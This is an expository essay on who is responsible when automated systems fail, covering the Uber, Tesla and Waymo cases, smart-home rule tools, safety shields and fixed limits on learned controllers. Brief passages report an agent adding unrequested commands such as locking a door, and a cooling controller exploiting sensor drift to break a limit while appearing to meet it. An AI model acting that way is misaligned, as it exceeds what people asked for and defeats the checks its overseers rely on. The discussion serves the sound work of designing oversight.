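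The car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software kept switching its label for her between vehicle, pedestrian and "other", and never predicted her path. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when a crash was already unavoidable, and relied on the safety driver instead. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The safety driver, who had been looking down towards a phone, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

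A rough calculation shows how much time there was. At 45 mph a car travels about 20 metres a second, so it was some 113 metres away when the sensors detected Herzberg. Firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in 29 metres. With 1.2 seconds left, it was only about 24 metres away and could not have stopped, but immediate firm braking would have reduced the speed at impact to

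$$\sqrt{20.1^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 24} \approx 8 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 18 mph. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had enough time to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers could have designed the system to handle pedestrians in the middle of a road, or left the Volvo's automatic braking on. Five months earlier, Uber's managers had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and the programme had no formal safety plan, according to Streetsblog USA. Arizona's transport department could have overseen the tests more closely. Herzberg, who had drugs in her blood, was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Only the safety driver was convicted of a crime, after pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023.

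Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise here, because several people had the control that responsibility requires. People deliberately made the design decisions that mattered most, about hard braking and the Volvo's own safety system, and could have reversed them without retraining anything.

Elish's idea fits better, though not perfectly. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. The safety driver did deserve blame, because her one task was to watch the road and she failed at it for a long time. But blaming her was incomplete, because Uber depended on a kind of attention that decades of research had found people cannot keep up for hours. The NTSB called the distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and criticised Uber for doing too little to counter it.

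Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would extend some moral blame to Uber, which wanted to test unfinished software on public roads, and to Arizona's authorities, who wanted to attract technology companies. They also think both owed Herzberg's relatives an explanation. That seems right, though it is harder to say which individuals owed it.

### Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides the fault

A civil jury can divide responsibility between parties, which a criminal court deciding one defendant's guilt cannot do. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the best-known case. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up a phone, and the car ran through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who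 was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, made up of about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the case was still pending in November 2026. The company argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough to conclude that defects contributed and that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

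The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or roughly $130 million. A manufacturers' association has also supported Tesla, arguing that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

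Tesla shares responsibility for the crash if it could predict that some drivers would trust Autopilot too much. The jury did not have to decide whether anyone at the company could have predicted this particular crash. This is the reply to Matthias in practice. The driver is still responsible for taking his eyes off the road at 62 mph, and the jury put most of the fault on him.

By the victims' account, the case also resembles the lock whose engineers and owners each understood half of the problem. Elish quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, telling drivers in 2015 that the company's steering software was "not a case of abdicating responsibility". Tesla knew the system's limits. The driver was responsible, as Tesla maintained, but may have overestimated the system. A warning like Musk's shifts responsibility to people without making sure they understand what they are responsible for.

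The jury's percentages measure fault under Florida law, and an appeal could change or overturn them. They are still better evidence than Tempe that ordinary legal methods can deal with a shared failure, partly because the lawsuit put the company's conduct on trial along with the driver's.

### Waymo: nobody at the wheel

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with no driver who could be held responsible for harm. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to provide more than half a million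 rides a week on city streets.

A police car parked across a lane gives drivers a reason to stop. A driverless car that looks for a way around it treats it only as an obstacle, which is a clear failure of tracking. The passengers had no controls and could not have prevented this, so responsibility falls to the company and the state that permits the service. The problem of many hands remains inside the company, because mapping, training, testing and operations may all have contributed, but people outside know whom to ask.

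Other road users could still be blamed. Between 2015 and 2017 Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, published accident records for its test cars and attributed almost all the accidents to human drivers. Elish noticed that other drivers had often hit the cars from behind. Perhaps the cars were slower or more cautious than those drivers expected, in which case the cars' behaviour had also contributed to the accidents, though only the human drivers were blamed.

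Waymo's safety record is the best evidence for Simpson and Müller's position. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Someone who wants driverless cars off the roads because nobody is culpable for the crashes that remain has to explain why the crashes avoided matter less.

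But a company cannot answer a complaint about a fault it already knows about by citing the average. Carscoops reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of them without a fix. Once a company has announced a fault, it cannot use Matthias's defence that it had no way of knowing. If someone is hurt before the fix arrives, the relevant decision is the one to keep the cars running.

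### When correction means retraining

How long such a period lasts depends partly on how engineers correct a fault. If the lock follows the hand-written rule "unlock when a resident's phone is within ten metres", an engineer can add "and someone has entered the code". Anyone who reads the new rule can see that a phone alone no longer opens the door.

If the lock's behaviour is learned, there may be no single line of code to change. Engineers have to collect examples of thieves with stolen phones, which are rare, add them to the training data, retrain the model and test it. Training the lock to refuse thieves may also make it refuse a child who has just been given a new phone, so the engineers have to test for faults that the old version didn't have.

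Testing a rare fault takes a lot of data. Suppose the company wants to be 95 per cent confident that the new lock opens wrongly less than once in 10,000 times. If the true rate were exactly $p$, the chance of seeing no error in $n$ independent trials would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p} = 30{,}000$$

trials without a single error. That is a hundred homes for 300 days at one opening a day, and a single wrong opening means that the company needs more trials. The trials must also resemble the situations in which the fault occurs. Thirty thousand ordinary afternoons say very little about thieves.

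After the Tempe crash, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before the original impact, which by the arithmetic above is ample time. This was a good sign, but it covered only one crash, whose details the engineers already knew, and did not establish how the software would handle other people on other roads. Uber also made the Volvo's emergency braking available again while its own software was driving, a much simpler change that protected people whose behaviour the new software might also misread.

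When a fault is learned, nobody wrote a faulty line of code, so responsibility falls on the people who chose the training examples, set the acceptable error rate and approved the release. The company must also decide what to do while it retrains the model. The lock company can switch off automatic unlocking, so that families have to use their keys for a few months, or leave it on and accept a known risk on their behalf. The EU's new liability rules will affect who pays for a theft in that period, but the company is responsible for that choice whether or not it pays.

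It also becomes harder to establish afterwards who was responsible. If the lock keeps learning after the update, the 30,000 trials apply only to the version that the engineers tested. As with the Indiana heating controller, they can explain what the lock did on a particular afternoon only if somebody saved the version that was running then.

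## Using machine learning to write rules people can read

To fix a fault in a lock controlled by a machine-learning model, an engineer has to retrain the model and test it again, whereas a written rule can be edited directly. Machine learning can also be used to propose written rules, which a person reads, edits and approves, and the house then runs only the approved rules. How the software arrived at a rule matters less in this case, because the person can judge the rule itself. If the front door opens when it shouldn't, the resident can look up which rule opened it.

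Researchers have built tools that write readable rules from a condition the home must always meet, a record of what people did, or an ordinary sentence.

### Starting from what must never happen

People often know what must never happen at home without knowing which rules would prevent it. For *AutoTap*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2019) asked 71 owners of smart devices for statements that should always or never be true of their homes. Nearly all the answers fitted seven templates, such as "[state] should never be active while [state]". In the tool of the same name, a user fills in a template from drop-down lists, and the software works out the rules by logic alone, without fitting anything to data.

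Suppose the resident of the example home chooses "the front door should never be unlocked while nobody is home". The door is locked or unlocked and the house is occupied or empty, which makes four joint states, and AutoTap models every event that moves the house from one to another. Only one state breaks the condition, and the house can enter it in two ways. AutoTap finds both and writes a rule for each:

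- If the last person leaves while the door is unlocked, lock the door.
- If the door unlocks while nobody is home, lock the door.

The software considers only actions that a device can perform, so it will not propose making somebody come home. It also preserves all permitted behaviour, so it cannot meet the condition by keeping the door permanently locked.

Many people would write only one of these rules. Zhang and colleagues gave 78 people seven everyday tasks each from a set of 14, and had some write rules and others state conditions. In one task, a robot vacuum cleaner kept getting stuck on the curtain's drawstring, which lay on the floor when the curtains were open. Fewer than 5 per cent of the people writing rules wrote both of the rules needed, while more than 55 per cent of those stating conditions did so correctly. The people stating conditions did better on all 14 tasks, though the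 difference was statistically significant on only five. The researchers had based the tasks on wishes that people had already expressed as conditions, which favoured AutoTap. Participants rated the two interfaces about equally easy to use.

AutoTap then turned 157 of the participants' 158 correct sets of conditions into working rules. It failed on the set that required an oven door to be both closed and locked whenever a certain person was in the kitchen, because it could respond to an event with only one action.

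It typically fails because of the wording. Some people in the vacuum task chose "the curtain is open and the vacuum is on should always occur together", which starts the vacuum whenever someone opens the curtain. In the example home, "the door is locked and nobody is home should always occur together" would also forbid a locked door while somebody is home, so the door would unlock itself when a resident came home and whenever anyone locked it for the night.

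Even the correct wording has a flaw. When a child comes home to an empty house and unlocks the door, the second rule locks it again unless the system has already registered the child as home. The software guarantees that the rules meet the condition, but not that the family chose the right condition. Because the rules are text, a parent might notice the problem. A better condition would be "the door should always lock within one minute after the last person leaves", which also fits one of the templates.

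### Starting from what people did

A resident who can't state a condition may still reveal it through behaviour. Mozer's lights learned from behaviour too, but they never produced written rules that a resident could reject. *Trace2TAP* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that does produce them, using a time-stamped log of sensor readings and people's manual actions. For each action, such as locking the door, the tool finds the sensors whose readings are statistically related to it. A logic solver then lists every rule built from those sensors that would have reproduced more than a set share of the actions. There are usually many rules, so the tool groups similar ones, ranks them and shows when each would have triggered.

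Suppose the resident locked the front door by hand on each of 30 nights. The rule "If it turns 23:00, lock the door" would have matched 26 of them, but on the other four it would have locked out a teenager. The rule "If the bedroom lamp turns off, lock the door" would have matched only 20 nights but never acted too early. A common way to score such rules combines precision $P$, the share of the rule's actions that were right, with recall $R$, the share of the wanted actions that it took:

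$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the clock rule, $P$ and $R$ are both 26/30, so $F_1$ is 0.87. For the lamp rule, $P$ is 1 and $R$ is 20/30, so $F_1$ is 0.80. Software that chose the higher score would pick the clock rule, but a parent would probably pick the lamp rule and lock the door by hand on the other ten nights.

Zhang (2022), in *End-User Programming in Smart Homes with Trigger-Action Programs*, reports a field study that supports offering people a choice of rules. In seven offices, people operated their devices by hand for four months and then reviewed the proposed rules in an interview. They found rules they were willing to use for almost all the actions they had done by hand. The median rank of the rules they chose was second, and they sometimes preferred a rule with a worse score. These results cover only which rules people picked, and people have less to disagree about with an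 office lamp than with a family's front door.

An earlier trial in another office shows the typical failure. The occupant usually switched off the lamp on going home and then closed the door, so the tool proposed turning the lamp off once the door had been closed for three minutes. The occupant approved this rule, but sometimes closed the door to concentrate, and then the lamp went out. After the occupant had switched it back on several times, the tool proposed adding the condition that the motion sensor detects no motion. Anyone who reads the new rule can see that it will still turn the lamp off if a person sits very still with the door closed.

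The log also doesn't show whether people wanted what happened. For example, a lamp may have stayed on all night only because somebody forgot to turn it off.

### Starting from a sentence

Speaking is easier than filling in a template or waiting months for a log. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming*, used a language model to turn speech and gestures into complicated rules, and reported 91.7 per cent accuracy. They also showed that the task is hard because people correct themselves as they speak. One user asked for a sleep mode that would start when they lay on the couch, then added that lying down didn't need to trigger it, so software that missed the correction would write the wrong rule.

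IoTGPT, the home agent that Yu and colleagues built, runs its proposed commands in a simulated copy of the home before showing them to the user, and the language model corrects any that cause errors. Yu and colleagues tested it on 97 requests, 32 of which called for a standing rule. Starting with an empty memory, it produced all the required commands for up to 83.5 per cent of requests, depending on the language model. That score does not cover settings such as temperature and volume.

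Running commands in a simulated home can show which ones a device would reject, but not which valid ones nobody asked for. Depending on the language model, 8 to 22 per cent of requests led to at least one extra command. When the request was to save energy if nobody was home, IoTGPT also proposed locking the door. Many families would welcome this, but whoever reviews the rule has to notice the extra command and consider who might be outside without a key.

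A more typical failure of language models is to drop a rule's trigger. Yu and colleagues had 15 people set up three automations using IoTGPT, an ordinary app and an earlier agent called SAGE. SAGE got the two harder ones wrong for every participant because it treated a standing rule as an immediate command. In the example home, "when the last person leaves, turn the heating down to 16 °C" would turn the heating down at once, with everyone still indoors. IoTGPT set up all three correctly, but it still relies on the user to catch unsafe commands. One participant complained that a system had suddenly raised the television's volume to 100, and Yu and colleagues suggest a fixed, built-in cap.

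Standing automations are also much harder for language models than simple commands. On *SMH-Bench*, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 95.3 per cent of simple commands right but at most 71 per cent of the 150 automations. An automation counts as correct only if it would start under the same conditions as the reference rule and have the same effect. Both Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did worse on automations when they had to look up rooms and devices than when they had a summary of the whole home. GPT-5.4's score fell from 65.3 to 49.3 per cent.

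Better models will make fewer mistakes, but if a model wrote 95 per cent of rules correctly, a household with forty rules would still have about two faulty ones, and nothing in the text would show which they were. Someone who writes a rule badly knows what they meant, but someone who approves a model's rule has to work out what it does and compare that with what they wanted.

### Revising rules from people's judgements

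Rules that were right when somebody approved them can become wrong as the household changes. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses people's judgements to revise existing safety rules. The tool was designed for AI agents, which can run programs or control robots. It starts with rules written by experts and records of the agent's runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

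The tool collects the runs where the rules' results don't match the labels. It searches for the smallest combination of simple facts, such as "the robot is near a danger zone", that separates the unsafe runs the rules missed from the safe runs they blocked. It uses these facts to build possible edits, which add or remove a condition, or add an exception or a new rule. It keeps the edit that most improves $F_1$ and repeats the process until no edit helps, the score is high enough or it reaches a set number of rounds.

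Suppose an AI agent runs the example home under a rule that blocks every command to unlock the front door. The family marks nine blocked commands as safe, all given after a resident had entered the code. The tool would probably propose the exception "unless someone has entered the code", which a resident can check in seconds. But the tool can use only facts that someone has already written a test for, so if there is no test for whether the code has been entered, it can't propose that exception, however many commands the family labels.

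Ma and colleagues tried the tool on 191 runs of agents that execute code and 100 runs of simulated household robots. For the robots, the experts' rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 of the 52 unsafe runs. The revised rules missed three and raised four false alarms, which lifted $F_1$ from 0.49 to 0.93. That score counts all 52 unsafe runs, so it probably includes some the tool had learned from. On tasks set aside as new, $F_1$ for the robots was 0.84, as the rules missed about one unsafe run in nine and one alarm in five was false. For code, the score on new tasks was 0.96.

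In a home, the labels are the weak point. Ma and colleagues suggest collecting them from people who approve or reject an agent's actions as it works. But in Yan's experiment, people who approved actions one at a time let through about 40 per cent of those that went too far. A tool that used such approvals as labels would write exceptions for actions the rules should block. The exceptions would be easy to read, so the family would have a second chance to object, but only if someone read them more carefully than the original prompts.

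### Half-readable rules

Most of the rules above depend on things a person can check, such as the time or whether a door is open. Since May 2026, however, Google's Gemini for Home, an assistant for connected products that runs on the company's Gemini models, has been able to start a routine when something the user has described in words appears on camera. In the example home, the resident could write "When a courier leaves a parcel at the front door, turn on the porch light".

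This rule is only partly readable. The resident can see that the light depends on a parcel and on nothing else. But a model classifies whether the picture shows a courier leaving a parcel, and the rule doesn't state the boundary between a parcel and a bin bag as exactly as "below 20 °C" states a temperature limit. The system therefore runs on the model's interpretation of the description the resident approved.

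When an event is rare, a large share of a routine's starts can also be mistakes. Suppose the camera records 100 events a day, mostly neighbours, cats and cars, and one of them is a delivery. The model recognises 95 per cent of deliveries and mistakes 1 per cent of the other events for one. On average, the routine then starts 0.95 times a day for a real delivery and 0.99 times for something else, so about half of its starts are wrong, even though the model classifies about 99 per cent of events correctly. These mistakes hardly matter if the routine turns on a porch light, but they would matter a great deal if it unlocked the door for "a family member carrying shopping".

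Users have complained that the camera routines are unreliable and that logs are missing. These complaints don't show how often the routines fail, but a missing log is serious even if failures are rare. If the light stays off and there is no log, the resident can't tell whether the model missed the parcel, the routine failed to run or the lamp lost its connection. A log of only the trigger and the action would narrow down the cause, but to explain the mistake, the resident would also need the picture and the model's description of it.

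Households can make half-readable rules safer by adding a condition that a simple sensor can check. If the door unlocks only when the camera recognises a family member and someone has entered the code, a mistake by the model can't open the door on its own. A mistake can still lock out a family member, so the family should keep a key.

### Readable is not the same as understood

The case for all these tools assumes that people understand rules they can read. Ma and colleagues found some support for this. Ten practitioners with machine learning experience gave the revised rules 4.97 out of 5 for how easy it was to see the reasons for a decision. A language model that classified the same runs and gave explanations scored 3.45. The gap was wider for how easy each approach would be to improve, with 4.83 for the rules and 2.73 for the language model.

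But the practitioners saw the correct answer next to each explanation, and nobody asked them to predict what a rule would do in a new case. In studies that did require predictions, including Huang and Cakmak's, people often misread even short if-then rules.

Longer rules also take more background knowledge to understand. One program that Chan and colleagues describe sends a reminder to check the stove if the front door opens while the stove is on. The program treats the stove as on if either of two plugs on the kitchen counter draws power, so opening the door while a kettle plugged in there is boiling would presumably also trigger the reminder. A programmer who knew the kitchen could find this by reading the code, but most residents couldn't. They would understand it at once if someone told them that the program treats a boiling kettle as a stove left on.

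Showing people what a rule would do is therefore probably more useful than showing them only its text. Trace2TAP shows what a rule would have done in the past. A parent who sees the four nights on which the clock rule would have locked the door too early can spot the problem without analysing the rule. Past records can't reveal a problem that has never come up, such as one that would arise the first time a grandparent stays the night.

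AutoTap covers situations that haven't happened yet, because it models every state the devices could be in. It can also check existing rules against a condition and repair them. In a test described in Zhang's thesis, AutoTap repaired 23 of 25 sets of rules that contained deliberate mistakes. One of the two it could not repair set the thermostat to 81 °F when the temperature rose above 80 °F. If two conditions contradict each other, AutoTap reports that no rules can satisfy both. This happens, for example, when one resident wants the window always open and another wants it closed whenever the air conditioning is on.

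Approving rules also takes less attention than approving actions. A resident might see 200 actions a day but only one new rule a month, and can choose when to read it. Rules still accumulate, though, and Zhang and colleagues found that people struggled to repair even small sets. A household could keep a short list of things that must never happen and have software check every new rule against it, whether a resident or a language model wrote the rule.

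## Fixed limits that the learned part cannot cross

A household can test a written rule against its list of things that must never happen before switching the rule on. A learned controller has no written rules, so software has to test each action as the controller chooses it. Usually, the controller proposes an action, a simple checker compares it with fixed limits, and a trusted fallback takes over if the action fails the check. In the example home, the checker could refuse to unlock the front door while nobody is home unless someone has entered the code. The fallback would keep the door locked, and the family would use their keys.

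For the limits to work, people have to understand the checker and the fallback, which can be short enough to read, but they don't have to understand the learned controller.

### Simple parts around a complicated one

Lui Sha set out the Simplex design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Sha's doctoral student Crenshaw (2008) explains that it combines two controllers so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's own, describe the complex part as faster but less reliable and the fallback as reliable but slower.

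Sha's example was a program that sorts a list using a new method that is fast but may contain mistakes. A checker reads through the output once to confirm that each item is at least as large as the one before and that none is missing. If the output fails, the program sorts the list with an old, slow method that engineers have proved correct. The program therefore always produces a sorted list, whatever the new method does, and the old method determines its minimum performance.

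Heating is harder than sorting a list, because a cold hour can't be discarded and redone. Suppose the resident's limit is that the house must never fall below 16 °C, and the fallback is a plain thermostat that turns the heating to full power. The checker has to hand control to the fallback while it can still keep the house above that limit. It is −10 °C outside. As on the February afternoon with the blinds, the house loses 0.2 kW for every degree of difference and cools by one degree for every 2 kWh it loses. At 16 °C it loses 5.2 kW, so without heating it cools by 2.6 degrees an hour. If the heating needs ten minutes to warm up, the house will cool by 0.4 degrees in that time, so the checker has to hand over at about 16.5 °C.

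If the heating can deliver only 4 kW, no handover temperature is high enough to keep the house above a limit of 16 °C in a long frost. The house will keep cooling towards 10 °C, where its heat losses match the heating's output.

### Working out where to stop

Software can calculate such handover points. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call the result a shield. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve, trying to save energy. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time.

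The software treats the problem as a game against the surroundings. It allows an action only if the controller could still avoid every forbidden state afterwards, however the water flows within the stated ranges. The shield therefore never lets the controller open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second could take the level to 99. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds could drain 3 litres. The software derived both limits from the capacity of the tank, the flows and the three-second rule, so nobody had to specify them.

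The controller can act freely between those levels. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a breach of the limits in some environment that fits the model.

A shield can work before the learned controller, by giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, by replacing unsafe choices. Engineers can add the second kind to a finished controller without retraining it. But a controller trained behind such a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield replaces them each time. If a company removed the shield after training because it rarely had to replace an action, the controller could then take unsafe actions that the shield would have blocked.

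The experiments were all simulations. In one, a car learning to drive around a block was still hitting walls at the end of the run without a shield. With one, it never crashed and learned faster. In a submarine video game, the shield kept the learner from breaking two safety rules without changing the score.

The guarantee holds only while the surroundings behave as the model assumes. If a surge in pressure pushes 3 litres a second into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres could take the level to 102. The proof does not cover this case because the game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller.

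*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from the code of a simulated world, so people don't have to write it. The tool computes the shield once before training and lets users choose how strict it is. In one test world, an agent has to cross slippery ground beside lava, and in the other it has to avoid a pursuer. Both worlds already exist as code, but a family's house doesn't, so somebody would still have to describe it. Users also never need to look at the model, so they are less likely to spot a wrong flow rate.

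### Limits in working cooling plants

Google has used fixed limits on real equipment. In 2016 its AI company, DeepMind, announced software that advised staff on how to cool the buildings that house Google's servers. The headline of Evans and Gao (2016), *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, gives the saving as 40%, though Google (2016) also worded it as "up to 40 percent". According to ACHR News' *Machine Learning Reduces Google Data Center Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016), the software predicted the effect of each recommendation so that its advice stayed within the plant's operating limits. Managers made the final check by deciding whether to follow each recommendation, as MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) explains.

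Two years later Google let the software run the cooling in several data centres directly. According to Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), the change grew out of feedback from staff, who found that carrying out the software's recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

Every five minutes, the cloud-based software takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain and those that would break limits set by the operators, then sends the best of the rest to the data centre. The data centre's control system then checks these actions against its own limits before carrying them out.

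The local check is separate from the online service, so even if a faulty update to the service damaged both the predictions and the first check, the resulting actions would still have to pass the local one. If the software breaks a limit, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Staff can turn off AI control at any time, and the plant then returns smoothly to its hand-written rules.

This arrangement partly answers Bainbridge's objection that nobody can supervise a computer that decides faster and better than they do. The operators decide beforehand, with time to think, what would be unacceptable, so they no longer judge each action as it happens.

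Savings rose from 12 per cent at the launch to about 30 per cent nine months later, measured against past performance. Gamble and Gao had kept the software within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The narrow range may explain part of the gap between 30 and 40 per cent, although the two figures come from different tests. One operator remarked, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," though the operating limits were also rules and would improve only if people revised them.

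*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials of a similar method at two sites run with the equipment company Trane. One was a university's cooling plant, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and the building's hand-written rules ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less in the mixed building, and stayed within the comfort limits about as well as the hand-written rules did. This is a tougher comparison than the constant setting in Indiana, because engineers had tuned the hand-written rules before the trial.

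The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions. For example, it could set a chiller, which cools the water, only to temperatures between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 and 11 °C). Software can guarantee a limit like this by never proposing a value outside the range.

Another 24 limits applied to results, such as the temperature that the water actually reaches. These depend on weather and demand, so ten neural networks predicted the result of each action, and the software kept the action only if

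$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ measures how much the ten networks' predictions differ, $u$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ is the level of caution, which Luo and colleagues set to 1. With a limit of 45 °F, an action with an average prediction of 44.4 °F passes if $\sigma$ is 0.5 but fails if $\sigma$ is 1.

The checker for these 24 limits was therefore also learned, which is a weaker arrangement than Sha's. If all ten networks agree on a wrong prediction, a bad action passes. Luo and colleagues accepted that they could not guarantee these limits, and some small breaches were permissible. Control returned to the hand-written rules if a breach grew too large or if no action passed the checks. The researchers or Trane could also switch the learned controller off, and only Trane could switch it back on.

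Alternating the two controllers also meant that the fallback ran regularly. If a plant relies on its learned controller all year, staff may discover only in an emergency that the old rules no longer suit the equipment.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still cites this trial as its evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and notes that it was two experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. The survey doesn't count Google's data centres because it requires a public primary source showing that reinforcement learning was used there, but Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call the data-centre algorithm similar to theirs. The limits apply to an action however the software chose it, whether or not it used reinforcement learning.

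### When limits are wrong or too tight

The managers of the two sites could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to list all such situations in advance. Some limits were complicated. For example, the limit on one temperature depended on six other quantities, some of which could change over time.

Limits that made sense separately could also conflict. Sometimes no action satisfied all of them, and the researchers had to work out with Trane which ones to relax. At other times they noticed that the hand-written rules were taking actions that the learned controller would also have taken if the limits had allowed it.

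Whoever sets the limits for a learned controller also decides how much of its benefit to give up, and a limit can be so tight that learning has nothing to add. A heating controller saves money partly by storing heat in the house when electricity is cheap or the sun is shining. The example home stores 2 kWh per degree, so if the resident allows any temperature between 18 and 22 °C, the controller can store up to 8 kWh. If the resident allows only 19.5 to 20.5 °C, it can store only 2 kWh, and an ordinary thermostat would do nearly as well.

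Checkers also depend on sensors. Luo and colleagues found sensors that were stuck, sensors whose readings jumped suddenly, and sensors that used different units from the limits. A unit mismatch could make a limit useless. If the maximum is 45 °F and the sensor reports 10 °C as "10", the check compares 10 with 45 and passes, even though the water is at 50 °F.

Slow sensor drift is harder to notice. At one point the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the water supply. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, because the main sensor would then read 45 °F, the highest value allowed. This was a good setting if the main sensor was right, but if it read 2 °F too low, the water was at 47 °F and the controller was breaking the limit while appearing to meet it. A second sensor helps only if someone has decided what to do when the two disagree.

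### A safe distance, and who is to blame

One approach for cars is to write a mathematical limit and prove that it prevents crashes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that road tests alone cannot show that a self-driving car is safe. To show that its car kills someone no more than once in a billion hours, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and then start again after every change to the car's planning software. A limit outside the learned part stays in force when engineers retrain that part.

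The three worked for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its simplest limit is the distance one car must keep behind another in the same lane:

$$d = vt + \frac{at^2}{2} + \frac{(v + at)^2}{2b} - \frac{w^2}{2B}$$

Here $d$ is the safe distance, $v$ is the speed of the rear car, and $w$ is the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is $t$, and $a$ is the most it may accelerate during that time. After that it must brake at a rate of at least $b$. $B$ is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car. A negative result counts as zero.

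The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives the distance it needs to stop. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the gentlest braking is 4 m/s² and the hardest is 8 m/s². Then

$$d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ metres}$$

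With a response time of one second, the distance rises to 56.5 metres.

While the gap is larger than this, the learned part can drive without restriction. Once the gap is too small, the rear car may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² for the first half-second, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. If several cars are nearby, the strictest of the resulting limits applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this procedure never hits the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof for driving along a lane, and a way to turn the proved model into program code without losing the guarantee.

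The proof doesn't determine which braking rates to assume. Assuming that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 cuts the safe distance from 40.4 to 22 metres, which is dangerous if the road is wet and the car can't brake that hard. Assuming instead that the front car could stop instantly raises the distance from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that such caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and want regulators to set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the underlying distinction between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

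The same numbers determine responsibility for a crash, which falls on a car that did not respond to the danger as required. Suppose the two cars are 41 metres apart and the front car brakes at 7 m/s². The rear car has room to stop, so if it hits the front car, it is responsible, because it must have accelerated too much or braked too late or too gently. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s², the rear car can do everything required and still hit it. The front car is then responsible because it braked harder than 8 m/s², apparently even if it was avoiding a child.

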